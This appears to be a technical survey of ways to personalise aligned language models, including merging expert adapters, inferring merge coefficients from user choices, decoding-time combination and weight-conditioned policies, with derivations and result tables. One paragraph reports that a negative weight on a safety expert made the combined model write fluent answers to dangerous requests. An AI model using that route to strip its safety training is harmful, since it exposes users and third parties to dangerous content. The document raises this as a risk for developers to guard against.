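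$$W_{\text{factors}}=W_0+\gamma\Big(\sum_t\lambda_tB_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t\lambda_tA_t\Big),\qquad W_{\text{products}}=W_0+\gamma\sum_t\lambda_tB_tA_t.$$

Averaging the adapters' factors can give a different result from averaging their products. Suppose each factor is a single number and $\gamma=1$, and that one expert has factors $(1,1)$ and the other $(-1,-1)$. Both products are 1, so the experts behave identically, and averaging the products gives 1. But the averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0 and the merged adapter loses all of the experts' training.

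Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, derive the difference in general. With $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ for the averaged factors,

$$W_{\text{factors}}-W_{\text{products}}=-\gamma\sum_t\lambda_t(B_t-\bar B)(A_t-\bar A).$$

The difference between the two methods vanishes if all the experts share the same $A$ or the same $B$. Starting every adapter from the same values should make complete cancellation unlikely, but the two methods may still give different results after the adapters are trained separately.

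The problem can grow with the number of experts. Averaging the factors gives expert $t$'s own product a weight of $\lambda_t^2$ instead of $\lambda_t$, and the rest of the update consists of cross terms such as $B_1A_2$, which nobody trained. With 29 experts and equal coefficients, each expert's own product has a weight of 1/841 instead of 1/29. The cross terms make up the shortfall if the factors have stayed similar, but otherwise the merged model contains little of what any expert learned.

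Averaging the products avoids this, but the result no longer fits into an adapter of the original size. Merging 29 adapters of width 8 can require an adapter of width up to 232, unless the developer adds the correction to the full weight matrix instead.

### Inferring the coefficients from a user's choices

Few people could say how much they care about each of 29 objectives, but choosing between two outputs is easier. Shen and colleagues' method, Bayesian pairwise merging (BPM), turns such choices into merge coefficients. It starts from a distribution over possible reward weights and updates it using the user's choices.

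For each comparison, BPM scores both outputs on every objective, using rewards rescaled to the same mean and spread. It subtracts one output's scores from the other's and divides by the largest difference, which gives a vector $d$ of numbers between −1 and 1. The *likelihood* is the Bradley-Terry model with reward weights $w$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$P(\text{the user picks A over B})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{w^\top d}{\tau}\right).$$

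Temperature describes how consistently someone chooses, with a high temperature meaning that their choices are almost random. Dividing by the largest difference discards the size of the gap, so two nearly identical outputs can count as much as two that are far apart.

The *prior* for the weights is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which covers every set of non-negative weights that sum to one, and its mean gives every policy the same weight. The temperature has a separate prior centred on 2. BPM combines the priors with the likelihood and uses the average weights under the resulting distribution, the *posterior mean*, as the merge coefficients. A user who has made no choices therefore gets the uniform merge, with equal coefficients.

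Suppose there are two objectives, a flat prior and a temperature fixed at 0.5. The user picks an output that scores 1 higher than the alternative on the first objective and 1 lower on the second, so $d=(1,-1)$. The posterior mean of the first objective's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.64 after this pick, and to about 0.89 after ten such picks. *Maximum likelihood*, which ignores the prior and takes the weights that best fit the choices, would set that weight to 1 after the first pick. The prior keeps a few choices from moving BPM's weights too far, but it also means BPM needs more choices to learn a strong preference.

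With many objectives, the estimated weights depend heavily on the prior. Shen and colleagues prove that $n$ comparisons can inform the weights in at most $n$ directions. A set of 29 weights can vary in 28 directions, so ten comparisons give no direct evidence about at least 18 of those directions.

BPM estimates the user's reward weights, but merging requires merge coefficients. Shen and colleagues assume that using the user's true reward weights as merge coefficients earns that user the most reward, which is the rule $\lambda=w$ stated as a formal condition. The assumption fails in the two-parameter example, where the best coefficients for a user with equal weights are 0.29 and 0.71. BPM still produces a model in such cases, but even perfect knowledge of the user's weights would not guarantee the best merge.

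### How good are the inferred coefficients?

Shen and colleagues tested BPM on summaries of radiology reports with 29 experts, image captions with 21, and short stories with 16. The users were 19 personas, each a language model with a written description of someone's preferences. The same model with the same description supplied the choices and later judged the results on new inputs. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and kept only the choices that didn't change.

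The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the personas preferred BPM's output to that of each alternative. A figure below 50 means the alternative did better.

| Alternative | Radiology, 100 choices | Radiology, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
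| Original model, no experts | 76.8 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 81.4 |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 |
| Uniform merge, with written principles inferred from the choices | 74.4 | 88.6 | 48.2 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| DPO, trained separately for each persona | 37.9 | 57.6 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

BPM clearly beats the uniform merge, and Shen and colleagues found some gain in every task with as few as ten choices. But the uniform merge may be a weak baseline, particularly for radiology. BPM's win rate there is much higher against the uniform merge than against the original model, which suggests that merging all 29 experts equally made the model worse. This evidence is only tentative because Shen and colleagues caution against comparing rows, but they averaged LoRA factors, which could degrade the model when there are 29 experts.

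Maximum likelihood did better than BPM in all six columns. It uses the same preference model without the prior, so the prior seems to have made the results worse overall. This is probably because averaging over plausible weights gives coefficients closer to uniform, which produce a less distinctive model. BPM's coefficients varied less between samples of 100 choices, but the personas often preferred the output from the maximum likelihood coefficients.

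Training a separate policy for each persona with DPO was also hard to beat. DPO won clearly in four of the six columns, roughly tied in one and lost in one. Even when only 100 choices about captions were available, the personas preferred the DPO model to the BPM model 92 per cent of the time. The main argument for BPM is that it avoids a training run for each user. A developer who can do those runs may get more from 100 choices by training on them directly than by using them to set coefficients.

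The posterior also indicates how uncertain the weights are. In simulations where choices followed BPM's model and prior, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true values 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25. But intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so the good coverage doesn't show that the comparisons had narrowed down the weights.

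All these results depend on simulated personas, and when the same language model acts as both user and judge, a method can score well by learning how that model interprets the description. Scoring stories by explicit criteria with hidden weights gave similar gains over the uniform merge, 65.7 per cent at 100 choices and 74.7 per cent at 500. In the only human test, the sole annotator was an author of the paper, who judged outputs while following two role descriptions in turn.

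### Fitting the coefficients directly

BPM first estimates reward weights and then assumes they will serve as coefficients. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, skip the first step and fit the coefficients themselves to the user's choices. In the main version of their method, the system combines the experts' logits, the scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities, instead of their parameters:

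$$\text{logit}_\lambda=\text{logit}_{\text{ref}}+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\text{logit}_k-\text{logit}_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The bracket is the change that expert $k$'s training made to the reference policy. A coefficient of 0.5 adds half of that change, and a coefficient of −0.5 subtracts half of it. The coefficients don't have to sum to one. A negative coefficient can represent a user's dislike of what an expert was trained to do, whereas a rewarded soup would need a second expert trained to do the opposite.

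To find the coefficients, Chow and colleagues use each expert's implicit reward from DPO, written $\hat r_k(y)$ for expert $k$. When the user picks $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big[\hat r_k(y_w)-\hat r_k(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression. The experts already fix the terms in square brackets, so only $\lambda$ remains to be learned, which takes very little computing time. The method resembles DPO for one user, but with 15 or 30 parameters instead of billions. Unlike BPM, it needs no separate reward scores for the responses.

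Chow and colleagues also bound how far the combined policy can fall short of one trained on the user's reward. The bound has three parts. The first measures how well the experts' learned scores can reproduce those of the user's optimal policy, the second measures how far the size of each coefficient is from the corresponding reward weight, and the third penalises negative coefficients. They concede that the bound can stay above zero even when the experts reproduce the optimal scores perfectly, so it doesn't establish their claim that the method can get "arbitrarily close" to a policy trained for the user.

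The proof also assumes that every reward is a linear function of features the reference model already computes, and that only a limited stretch of recent text matters. The first assumption is strong because, although reward models usually end in a linear layer, training normally also changes the features that layer uses.

The experiments used Gemma 3 models and three tasks, each with five simulated users who weren't included in the experts' training. The table compares the merged policy with one trained by RLHF for each user.

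| Task | Experts | Share of the individually trained policy's performance | Number of experts below which performance fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to varied prompts (UltraFeedback) | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Writing prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

Spectral souping also outperformed personalised soups, even after the researchers tuned the latter's coefficients. Sleep coaching had the lowest score and needed nearly all of its experts, so a larger set might have helped. The experts may also have been a poor match for the task, because they had learned to suit different personality types, while the simulated coaching users judged tone, understanding and the quality of advice.

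Shen and colleagues tested an adapted version of spectral souping on their own tasks. This version fitted signed coefficients to differences in reward scores and merged the experts' parameters instead of their logits. The personas preferred it to BPM in five of the six settings, where BPM won between 15.6 and 33.7 per cent of comparisons, and the two methods tied in the sixth. Some of this lead may come from allowing negative coefficients. But the adapted version also averaged the LoRA products, whereas BPM averaged the factors, so some of the lead may come from better merging rather than better coefficients.

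## How can separately trained policies be combined while they generate text?

Decoding-time combination keeps the experts separate and combines their next-token probabilities. It has a firmer theoretical basis than weight averaging because, if each expert is optimal for its own reward, a product of their probabilities is optimal for any weighted sum of those rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result in a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD).

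### The product rule

Suppose expert $i$ is the optimal policy for reward $r_i$, and all the experts share a reference policy and a penalty strength $\beta$. Each expert then has the form given earlier for one user's optimal policy, with reward $r_i$ and normalising constant $Z_i(x)$.

Now raise each expert's probability to the power of the user's reward weight $w_i$ and multiply the results. The weights sum to one, so the reference probabilities multiply back to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the exponents add:

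$$\prod_i\pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}=\frac{1}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\right).$$

The fraction in front doesn't depend on the response, so after rescaling, the product is exactly the optimal policy for a user whose reward is $\sum_i w_ir_i$. Computing it requires no reward model or further training. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of the experts' scores, which spectral souping also computes when its coefficients sum to one.

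The table takes the two users' optimal policies from the earlier example with responses A, B and C as experts. It compares the product of these experts with choosing one of them at random, using the weights as probabilities.

| Weights | Rule | A | B | C | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Product | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Random expert | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
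| 0.75 and 0.25 | Product | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.34 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | Random expert | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

At equal weights, the product matches the optimal policy for the average reward. Response B, the compromise, gains probability because both experts give it 0.35, while A and C are each very unlikely under one expert. Choosing an expert at random always leaves B at 0.35 and gives an expected reward barely above the untrained reference policy's.

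Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that the product of the models' probabilities concentrates on text that is likely under every model, whereas their average spreads over text that is likely under any of them. Their experiments on several text-generation tasks favoured the product. When probabilities are multiplied, any model with a positive weight can rule out a response by giving it a probability near zero.

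The product weights the rewards by $w_i$ only if every expert was trained with the same penalty $\beta$. If expert $i$ was trained with its own penalty $\beta_i$, the product optimises $\sum_i (w_i/\beta_i)r_i$, so an expert with half the penalty of the others counts twice as much as its weight suggests. A developer who knows the penalties can correct for this by changing the experts' exponents and setting the reference policy's exponent so that they all sum to one.

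The same algebra lets a user adjust how strongly preference training affects the model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) combines the logits of the reference policy and a single trained policy, with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. This approximates a policy trained with penalty $\beta/\lambda$, so setting $\lambda=2$ has roughly the same effect as halving the penalty.

### Why the token-by-token version is approximate

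The derivation concerns whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. MOD applies the product rule to the experts' next-token probabilities. The correct probability of a next token $s$, after the text $h$ written so far, has an additional factor:

$$P(s|h)\;\propto\;\prod_i\pi_i(s|h)^{w_i}\times\sum_{c}\prod_i\pi_i(c|h,s)^{w_i},$$

where $c$ runs over every possible continuation. The sum equals one if the experts agree exactly on what should follow $s$, and it shrinks as they disagree. Computing it would mean considering every text the model could still write, so MOD leaves it out.

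Suppose two equally weighted experts each give tokens X and Y a probability of 0.5. After X, both always write the same ending. After Y, one expert writes ending A 90 per cent of the time and ending B 10 per cent of the time, while the other has these probabilities reversed. The product over whole responses gives X a probability of 0.625, because the experts' probabilities for the endings match after X but differ after Y. The token rule gives X and Y 0.5 each because it uses only the probabilities of the next token.

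Chan and colleagues show the effect with GPT-2. They wanted to complete both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" with one person who fits both descriptions. Compared with the product over whole strings, the token rule put too much probability on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan.", because "a" is a likely next word after either opening. Across 200 completions, the correlation with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the token rule.

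Shi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for one good response instead of a full set of probabilities. The response with the highest product has the highest reference probability of all responses that earn at least as much weighted reward as it does. Finding it still requires a search, but MOD usually takes the highest-scoring token at each step, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may reduce quality.

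*Sequential Monte Carlo*, the method Chan and colleagues use, approximates the whole-response product more closely. It extends several candidate texts in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the product, and regularly replaces poor candidates with copies of better ones. As the number of candidates grows, it converges to the correct distribution, and in some of their tests adding candidates improved the results.

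Real experts aren't optimal either. Suppose each expert's log-probability for every response is within $L$ of the corresponding ideal expert's, and the reference policy's KL divergence from every real and ideal expert is at most $C$. Shi and colleagues prove that the whole-response product then falls short of the optimum by at most $2\beta e^{C}L$ (their statement omits $\beta$). This bound is weak for long responses, because an error of 0.1 per token can bring $L$ to 20 over 200 tokens.

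### MOD against rewarded soups

The most detailed comparison used Llama 2 7B and three experts, trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful, harmless and humorous. Shi and colleagues combined them with ten sets of mixed weights and scored the responses to 2,000 prompts with the reward models used in training. The table gives the weighted reward for six of the ten sets. Its last column gives the weighted reward of the best single expert for each set.

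| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | MOD | Rewarded soups | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

MOD beat rewarded soups at seven of the ten weightings. Shi and colleagues emphasise its 12.8 per cent advantage at equal weights, but that percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scales. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the optimal policies unchanged but reduce the advantage to 3.6 per cent. At all ten weightings, MOD scored lower than rewarded soups on helpfulness and higher on harmlessness and humour. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the two methods balance these objectives differently when given the same weights.

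More surprisingly, at all ten weightings a single expert earned a higher weighted reward than either method. This is consistent with the derivation, which guarantees the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty, because the single experts may have diverged further from the reference. Shi and colleagues couldn't check this for MOD, because it chose the top token at each step, which doesn't produce a distribution whose divergence they could measure.

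The rewards also measure quality imperfectly. When prompted to explain two-factor authentication, the humour expert generated "What do you mean by two factor authentication?" Combining the helpfulness and humour experts produced a proper explanation.

Results on other tasks were mostly favourable:

- On Reddit summaries, with one expert for quality and one for faithfulness, MOD's trade-offs were generally better than those of rewarded soups and even of policies retrained for each weighting. When balancing harmlessness with humour, retraining did better.
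- With Mistral 7B experts for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, whose training the researchers stopped early, equal-weight MOD averaged 59.5 over five quality scores. Rewarded soups averaged 57.8 and the best single expert 59.0. With three other penalties in place of the KL divergence, MOD beat rewarded soups each time but the best expert only once.
- MOD also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, which weight averaging can't do. With 75 per cent of the weight on the coding model, its coding score rose from 41.7 to 45.1 and its score on school mathematics from 33 to 44. Equal weights reduced the coding score to 22.0, below all three models.

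The derivation doesn't strictly cover the last case, because those models didn't share a reference policy. Some of the gain in mathematics presumably came from adding larger models, which scored 45.5 and 49.5 on their own.

### When averaging weights fails and averaging predictions doesn't

Averaging the experts' weights gives the same result as averaging their logits if the experts differ only in their final linear layer. Otherwise, the results can differ. No set of merge coefficients may produce the best policy, as in the two-parameter example behind bone soups. Shi and colleagues construct a small network where this happens but the product rule still gives the best policy.

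They also test a sign reversal like the one in the LoRA example. Reversing the sign of both the query and key matrices in an attention layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Doing this in the last two layers of one T5-large expert made rewarded soups noticeably worse. It did not affect MOD, which uses only the experts' predictions. As with LoRA, a shared starting point makes such reversals unlikely in practice.

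A safety expert can be used to make a model less safe if its weight is negative. Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness expert with a harmlessness expert, lowering the harmlessness weight to as little as −4 and raising the helpfulness weight to keep the sum at one. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 with the helpfulness expert alone to −14.88, and MOD wrote fluent answers to dangerous requests. Rewarded soups repeated a single word at most of these settings. Developers who let users set the weights should therefore block negative weights on the safety expert.

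### What the experts must have in common

MOD needs experts with the same vocabulary, so that their next-token probabilities refer to the same tokens. Chan and colleagues remove this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities over bytes. Unlike weight averaging, MOD doesn't need the experts to have the same architecture or number of parameters, but it runs every expert at every step.

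*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out a limitation that MOD shares with weight merging. Training optimises each expert for its own objective, and the trade-offs between objectives come only from a rule applied afterwards. If that rule is inaccurate for some weightings of the objectives, training does not correct it.

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with one learned from data. The experts are loaded as adapters on a shared model, and a small *gating network* uses the model's internal state at each layer to set how much of each expert to use there. The proportions can therefore differ between a safe prompt and a risky one, even for the same user. An evolutionary algorithm produces a varied set of gating networks, and the system selects the one whose measured rewards best suit the user's weights.

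In their tests, setting merge coefficients equal to the reward weights lost up to 24.7 per cent of the attainable reward. They report that their method did best among the adjustable methods on all three tasks. Their method requires reward models during this extra training, which MOD avoids.

### Steering a single model with rewards

A system can also approach the same optimal policy without experts by using reward models to guide the reference policy during generation. The simplest method, *best-of-N* sampling, generates several complete responses and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward. To guide a response before it is complete, a developer can train a *value function*, which predicts the final reward of an unfinished response. The system then favours tokens or passages with higher predicted rewards.

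Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, combine this kind of steering with a way to learn both the objectives and the user's weights. Their method, PReF, writes user $u$'s reward as

$$r(x,y,u)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y),$$

where the $\phi_j$ are *base rewards* shared by all users. The user's weights $\lambda_{u,j}$ may be negative and needn't sum to one. Nobody names the base rewards in advance, and the experiments used six or eight.

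PReF learns the weights and base rewards from a table of training choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by a few underlying patterns, gives initial estimates of both. A neural network then learns to predict the base rewards from the text, and further training adjusts the network and the weights together to fit the choices. The method needs many users to judge the same pairs, which few public datasets offer, so Shenfeld and colleagues relied largely on simulated judgements.

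### Choosing what to ask a new user

Once the base rewards are fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, with a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming too large. PReF saves effort by asking about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's earlier answers. Write $d$ for the difference between two responses' base rewards, a vector with one entry per base reward. The system looks for the pair with the largest

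$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1}d},\qquad H=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,d_sd_s^\top+\rho I.$$

The sum runs over the questions already asked, $p_s$ is the current estimated probability that the user would pick the first response in pair $s$, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. $H$ grows in the directions those questions have covered, so similar questions score lower.

For example, PReF might use two base rewards, one for length and one for formality, with $\rho=0.25$. Suppose a user has judged two pairs of responses that differed by 1 in length only, and gave contradictory answers, so the estimated weights are still zero. Another such pair scores 1.15, while a pair that differs by 1 in formality scores 2, so PReF asks about formality next. In a test with simulated users, choosing questions this way achieved with 15 answers what random questions achieved with more than 40.

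Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL on 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise and humorous responses. With 5 answers per user, PReF scored 77 per cent and VPL 78. With 20 answers PReF reached 85 while VPL levelled off at 80. (The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and a measure of prediction accuracy in another.)

On PRISM, PReF steered Qwen2.5 7B towards the estimated rewards of simulated versions of the participants. After 10 answers, it won 80.2 per cent of comparisons with unpersonalised responses. Putting the participants' own written instructions into the prompt won 61.9 per cent.

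### The test with GPT-4o

The study with real people had 28 volunteers, though the appendix reports results for 25. They were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each judged 30 pairs of responses. PReF selected the first 15 pairs to estimate the person's weights, using base rewards learned from the 84 simulated users. The other 15 pairs came from randomly chosen prompts and were used to measure how well the personalisation worked.

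Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't steer GPT-4o's next-token probabilities, so they used a version of best-of-N. GPT-4o wrote a default response and then revised it many times, each time following a random pair of traits. PReF picked the revision with the highest estimated reward for each participant. The participant then compared it with the default without knowing which was which. The personalised response won 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57.4 to 76.6. Some participants preferred it almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

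The result is good evidence that people liked the selected responses better than the default, but weaker evidence that personalisation was the reason. PReF chose from many revisions, while the default was a single draft, so a revision that most people would like better could win without any knowledge of the individual. Showing participants a revision selected for someone else would have separated the effect of personalisation from the effect of choosing a generally better response. The paper's abstract says the method needs only 10 answers, but this study used 15.

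### Guarding against the worst weighting

MOD and PReF both need weights for the user. When none are available, equal weights are the obvious default, but they can let one objective deteriorate as long as the others improve. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead look for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

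$$\max_\pi\min_w\;\sum_i w_iV_i(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $V_i$ is the predicted final reward on objective $i$. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), samples 16 candidate passages of 16 tokens each and predicts every objective's reward for each one. It then works out the least favourable weights, adds the passage with the highest weighted value to the response, and repeats the process.

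A strong penalty keeps the weights close to equal, while a weak one lets them concentrate on whichever objective is doing worst. In the three-response example, the least favourable weights are equal by symmetry, so the robust policy again gives the responses probabilities of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. It would differ from the equal-weight policy if one user's reward were harder to raise.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on helpfulness and harmlessness with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. GPT-4o scored each response separately on the two qualities, and a response won if its lower score beat the reference response's lower score. RMOD won 59.1 per cent of the time, against 57.6 per cent for the same procedure with equal weights. Even if GPT-4o scored responses to all 1,024 test prompts, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

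When the reward models scored the responses, RMOD had a clearer lead in worst-case reward, and both MOD and rewarded soups scored below the equal-weight procedure. RMOD still outperformed the equal-weight procedure with up to ten objectives, although the worst-case reward of both fell as objectives were added.

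## Can one policy be trained to cover the trade-offs between users?

Few new users will have exactly the same preferences as a user in the training data. If one training user likes terse answers and another likes exhaustive ones, a new user may want something in between. A conditioned policy could serve this person by *interpolation*, taking an input partway between those of the two training users, such as the midpoint of their latents, embeddings or reward weights.

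Interpolation works well if the policy earns close to the best attainable reward for the mixed preference and its behaviour changes gradually as the input moves from one user to the other. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best compromise earns 1.23 at the midpoint, while a policy that switched abruptly from user 1's optimum to user 2's would earn 1.17. Gradual change alone isn't enough, because a policy that grew steadily more likely to follow user 2's optimum would also earn 1.17 there.

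### Between user latents or embeddings

There is very little direct evidence on how a policy behaves when conditioned on a point between users' latents or embeddings, and the training methods give only weak reasons to expect it to behave well. P-DPO (Li et al.) trains the policy on each known user's embedding and on the generic embedding, but not on points between them. Moving from the generic embedding towards a user's might adjust the strength of personalisation, but this is a conjecture.

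VPL trains on latents drawn from its prior, some of which may fall between those of real users. The reward model predicts the reward for these latents, and its prediction at the midpoint between two users need not equal the average of their rewards. The closest result is probably Lau and colleagues' toy experiment with a simulated user of mixed tastes, but that policy was conditioned on the user's past choices instead of a latent.

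Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, prove a relevant bound for a policy that takes a risk level as input. Training maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses, and the risk level sets that fraction. Suppose the trained levels are at most $h$ apart, and the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result at each of them. At any level in between, it is then within

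$$\varepsilon+2Lh,$$

where $L$ limits how fast results can change with the level. Moving to a nearby trained level changes both the best attainable result and the policy's own result by at most $Lh$.

The same reasoning would apply to users, but it assumes the smoothness that needs to be demonstrated. It also needs closely spaced training points. Eleven points cover a unit interval in steps of 0.1, but a grid with the same spacing over 128 components would need $11^{128}$ points. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policy could still adjust to risk levels left out of training, and feeding the level into the parameters gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt.

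### Training on a range of reward weights

Reward weights make interpolation easier because they define the reward at every intermediate point. If two users have weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the weights (0.5, 0.5) give exactly the average of their rewards. Developers can therefore train the policy at intermediate points instead of relying on it to generalise.

1. Draw reward weights $w$ from a distribution $p$ over all the possible weights.
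2. Give the policy $w$ and a prompt $x$, and let it write a response $y$.
3. Score the response on every objective and compute the reward $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$.
4. Update the policy to make $y$ more or less likely, given $x$ and $w$, according to this reward.

Leaving out the KL penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,w)}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big].$$

Suppose a response scores 1 for harmlessness and −0.5 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.7 if the weights $w$ are 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, but −0.2 if they are reversed. The policy can do well in both cases only by using $w$.

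### Where the weights enter the model

These methods differ mainly in how the model receives the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park) compares several of them.

| Method | What the model receives | How it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-context | Target scores for the objectives, in the prompt | Supervised training on responses labelled with their scores |
| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | DPO on pairs of the model's own responses, labelled by weighted reward |
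| Panacea | Weights as singular values in its adapters | Reinforcement learning, DPO or supervised training |
| Conditional language policy | Weights that set the mixture of several copies of some parameters | Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward |

Unlike the other methods, Rewards-in-context uses prompts that specify the scores a response should achieve instead of how much each objective matters. It avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer must know the range of each reward and choose a rule for turning a user's weights into target scores. If the rule sets high targets for two conflicting objectives, the training data may contain no response that achieves both.

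Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights into the adapters themselves. The correction to each weight matrix is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,a_jb_j^\top\;+\;s\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,a_{k+i}b_{k+i}^\top,$$

where the vectors $a$ and $b$, the numbers $\sigma_j$ and the scale $s$ are all learned. The first sum is the same for everyone. In the second, each of the $m$ objectives has its own direction, and the user's weight sets how strongly that direction contributes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each direction has 8,192 numbers. The scale $s$ is necessary because the learned $\sigma_j$ are usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical reward weights. Zhong and colleagues tested up to ten objectives and report better trade-offs than rewarded soups, though Panacea did much worse in two later comparisons by other researchers.

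### Why the distribution of training weights matters

The distribution $p$ matters because, with limited capacity and training time, improving a network's policy for some weights can make it worse for others. It wouldn't matter if the network could reach the best policy for every set of weights at once, as long as $p$ covered them all.

Suppose 10 per cent of the sampled weights are hard to do well on. One policy scores 1.0 on the easy weights and 0.5 on the hard ones, and another scores 1.2 and 0.3. The second has the higher average, 1.11 against 0.95, so training favours it even though it does worse on the hard weights. Lee and colleagues prove the general version of this result.

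Developers usually sample weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. With two objectives, its parameter determines whether the samples are mostly compromises or extremes.

| Distribution | Both weights between 0.3 and 0.7 | One weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.5, 0.5) | 26% | 41% |
| Dir(1, 1), uniform | 40% | 20% |
| Dir(5, 5) | 80% | 0.2% |

When Lee and colleagues trained the same policy under each distribution, Dir(5, 5) gave the best trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst between humour and helpfulness. They also note that the best values for MO-ODPO differed between two benchmarks. A developer could try several distributions, but each one requires a training run.

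### Sampling the weights that the policy serves worst

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. Each prompt starts with a sentence stating the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Sampling starts from the uniform distribution, and each round has three stages.

1. The policy responds to eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution.
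2. An update to the Dirichlet parameters makes weights with low scores more likely. Each parameter $\alpha_i$ becomes $\alpha_i\exp(-\eta\,\hat g_i)$, where $\hat g_i$ estimates how much the average score would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on 64 prompts, with weights from the new distribution.

In the second stage, each response's score on an objective is the average of $\sigma(\text{reward gap})$ against the other responses in the batch, rather than its raw reward. As in VPL's remedy for differing reward scales, this prevents an objective with larger rewards from controlling the sampling. The policy still trains on the raw weighted reward. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting update as a heuristic, not an exact solution to the worst-case problem.

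The adversarial sampling keeps a whole distribution over weights because the single worst set could change abruptly from round to round. But a low reward doesn't always mean that the policy has room to improve. In the three-response example, the optimal policy earns 1.67 at each user's own weights but only 1.23 at equal weights, because compromises are worth less. The sampling could therefore keep returning to compromises that the policy already handles as well as possible. Measuring the shortfall from the best attainable reward would be better, but that requires training a separate policy for each set of weights.

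Lee and colleagues found that sampling concentrated on compromises. If it also did so for humour and helpfulness, it is unclear why MAESTRO avoided the poor results that Dir(5, 5) had on that pair.

### How good are MAESTRO's trade-offs?

The main comparison used Llama 2 7B and eleven sets of weights for each pair of objectives. The table gives each method's hypervolume and, under "worst", its weighted reward at the weights where it performs worst. Higher is better for both.

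| Method | Harmless and helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Humorous and helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Good and faithful summaries: hypervolume | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
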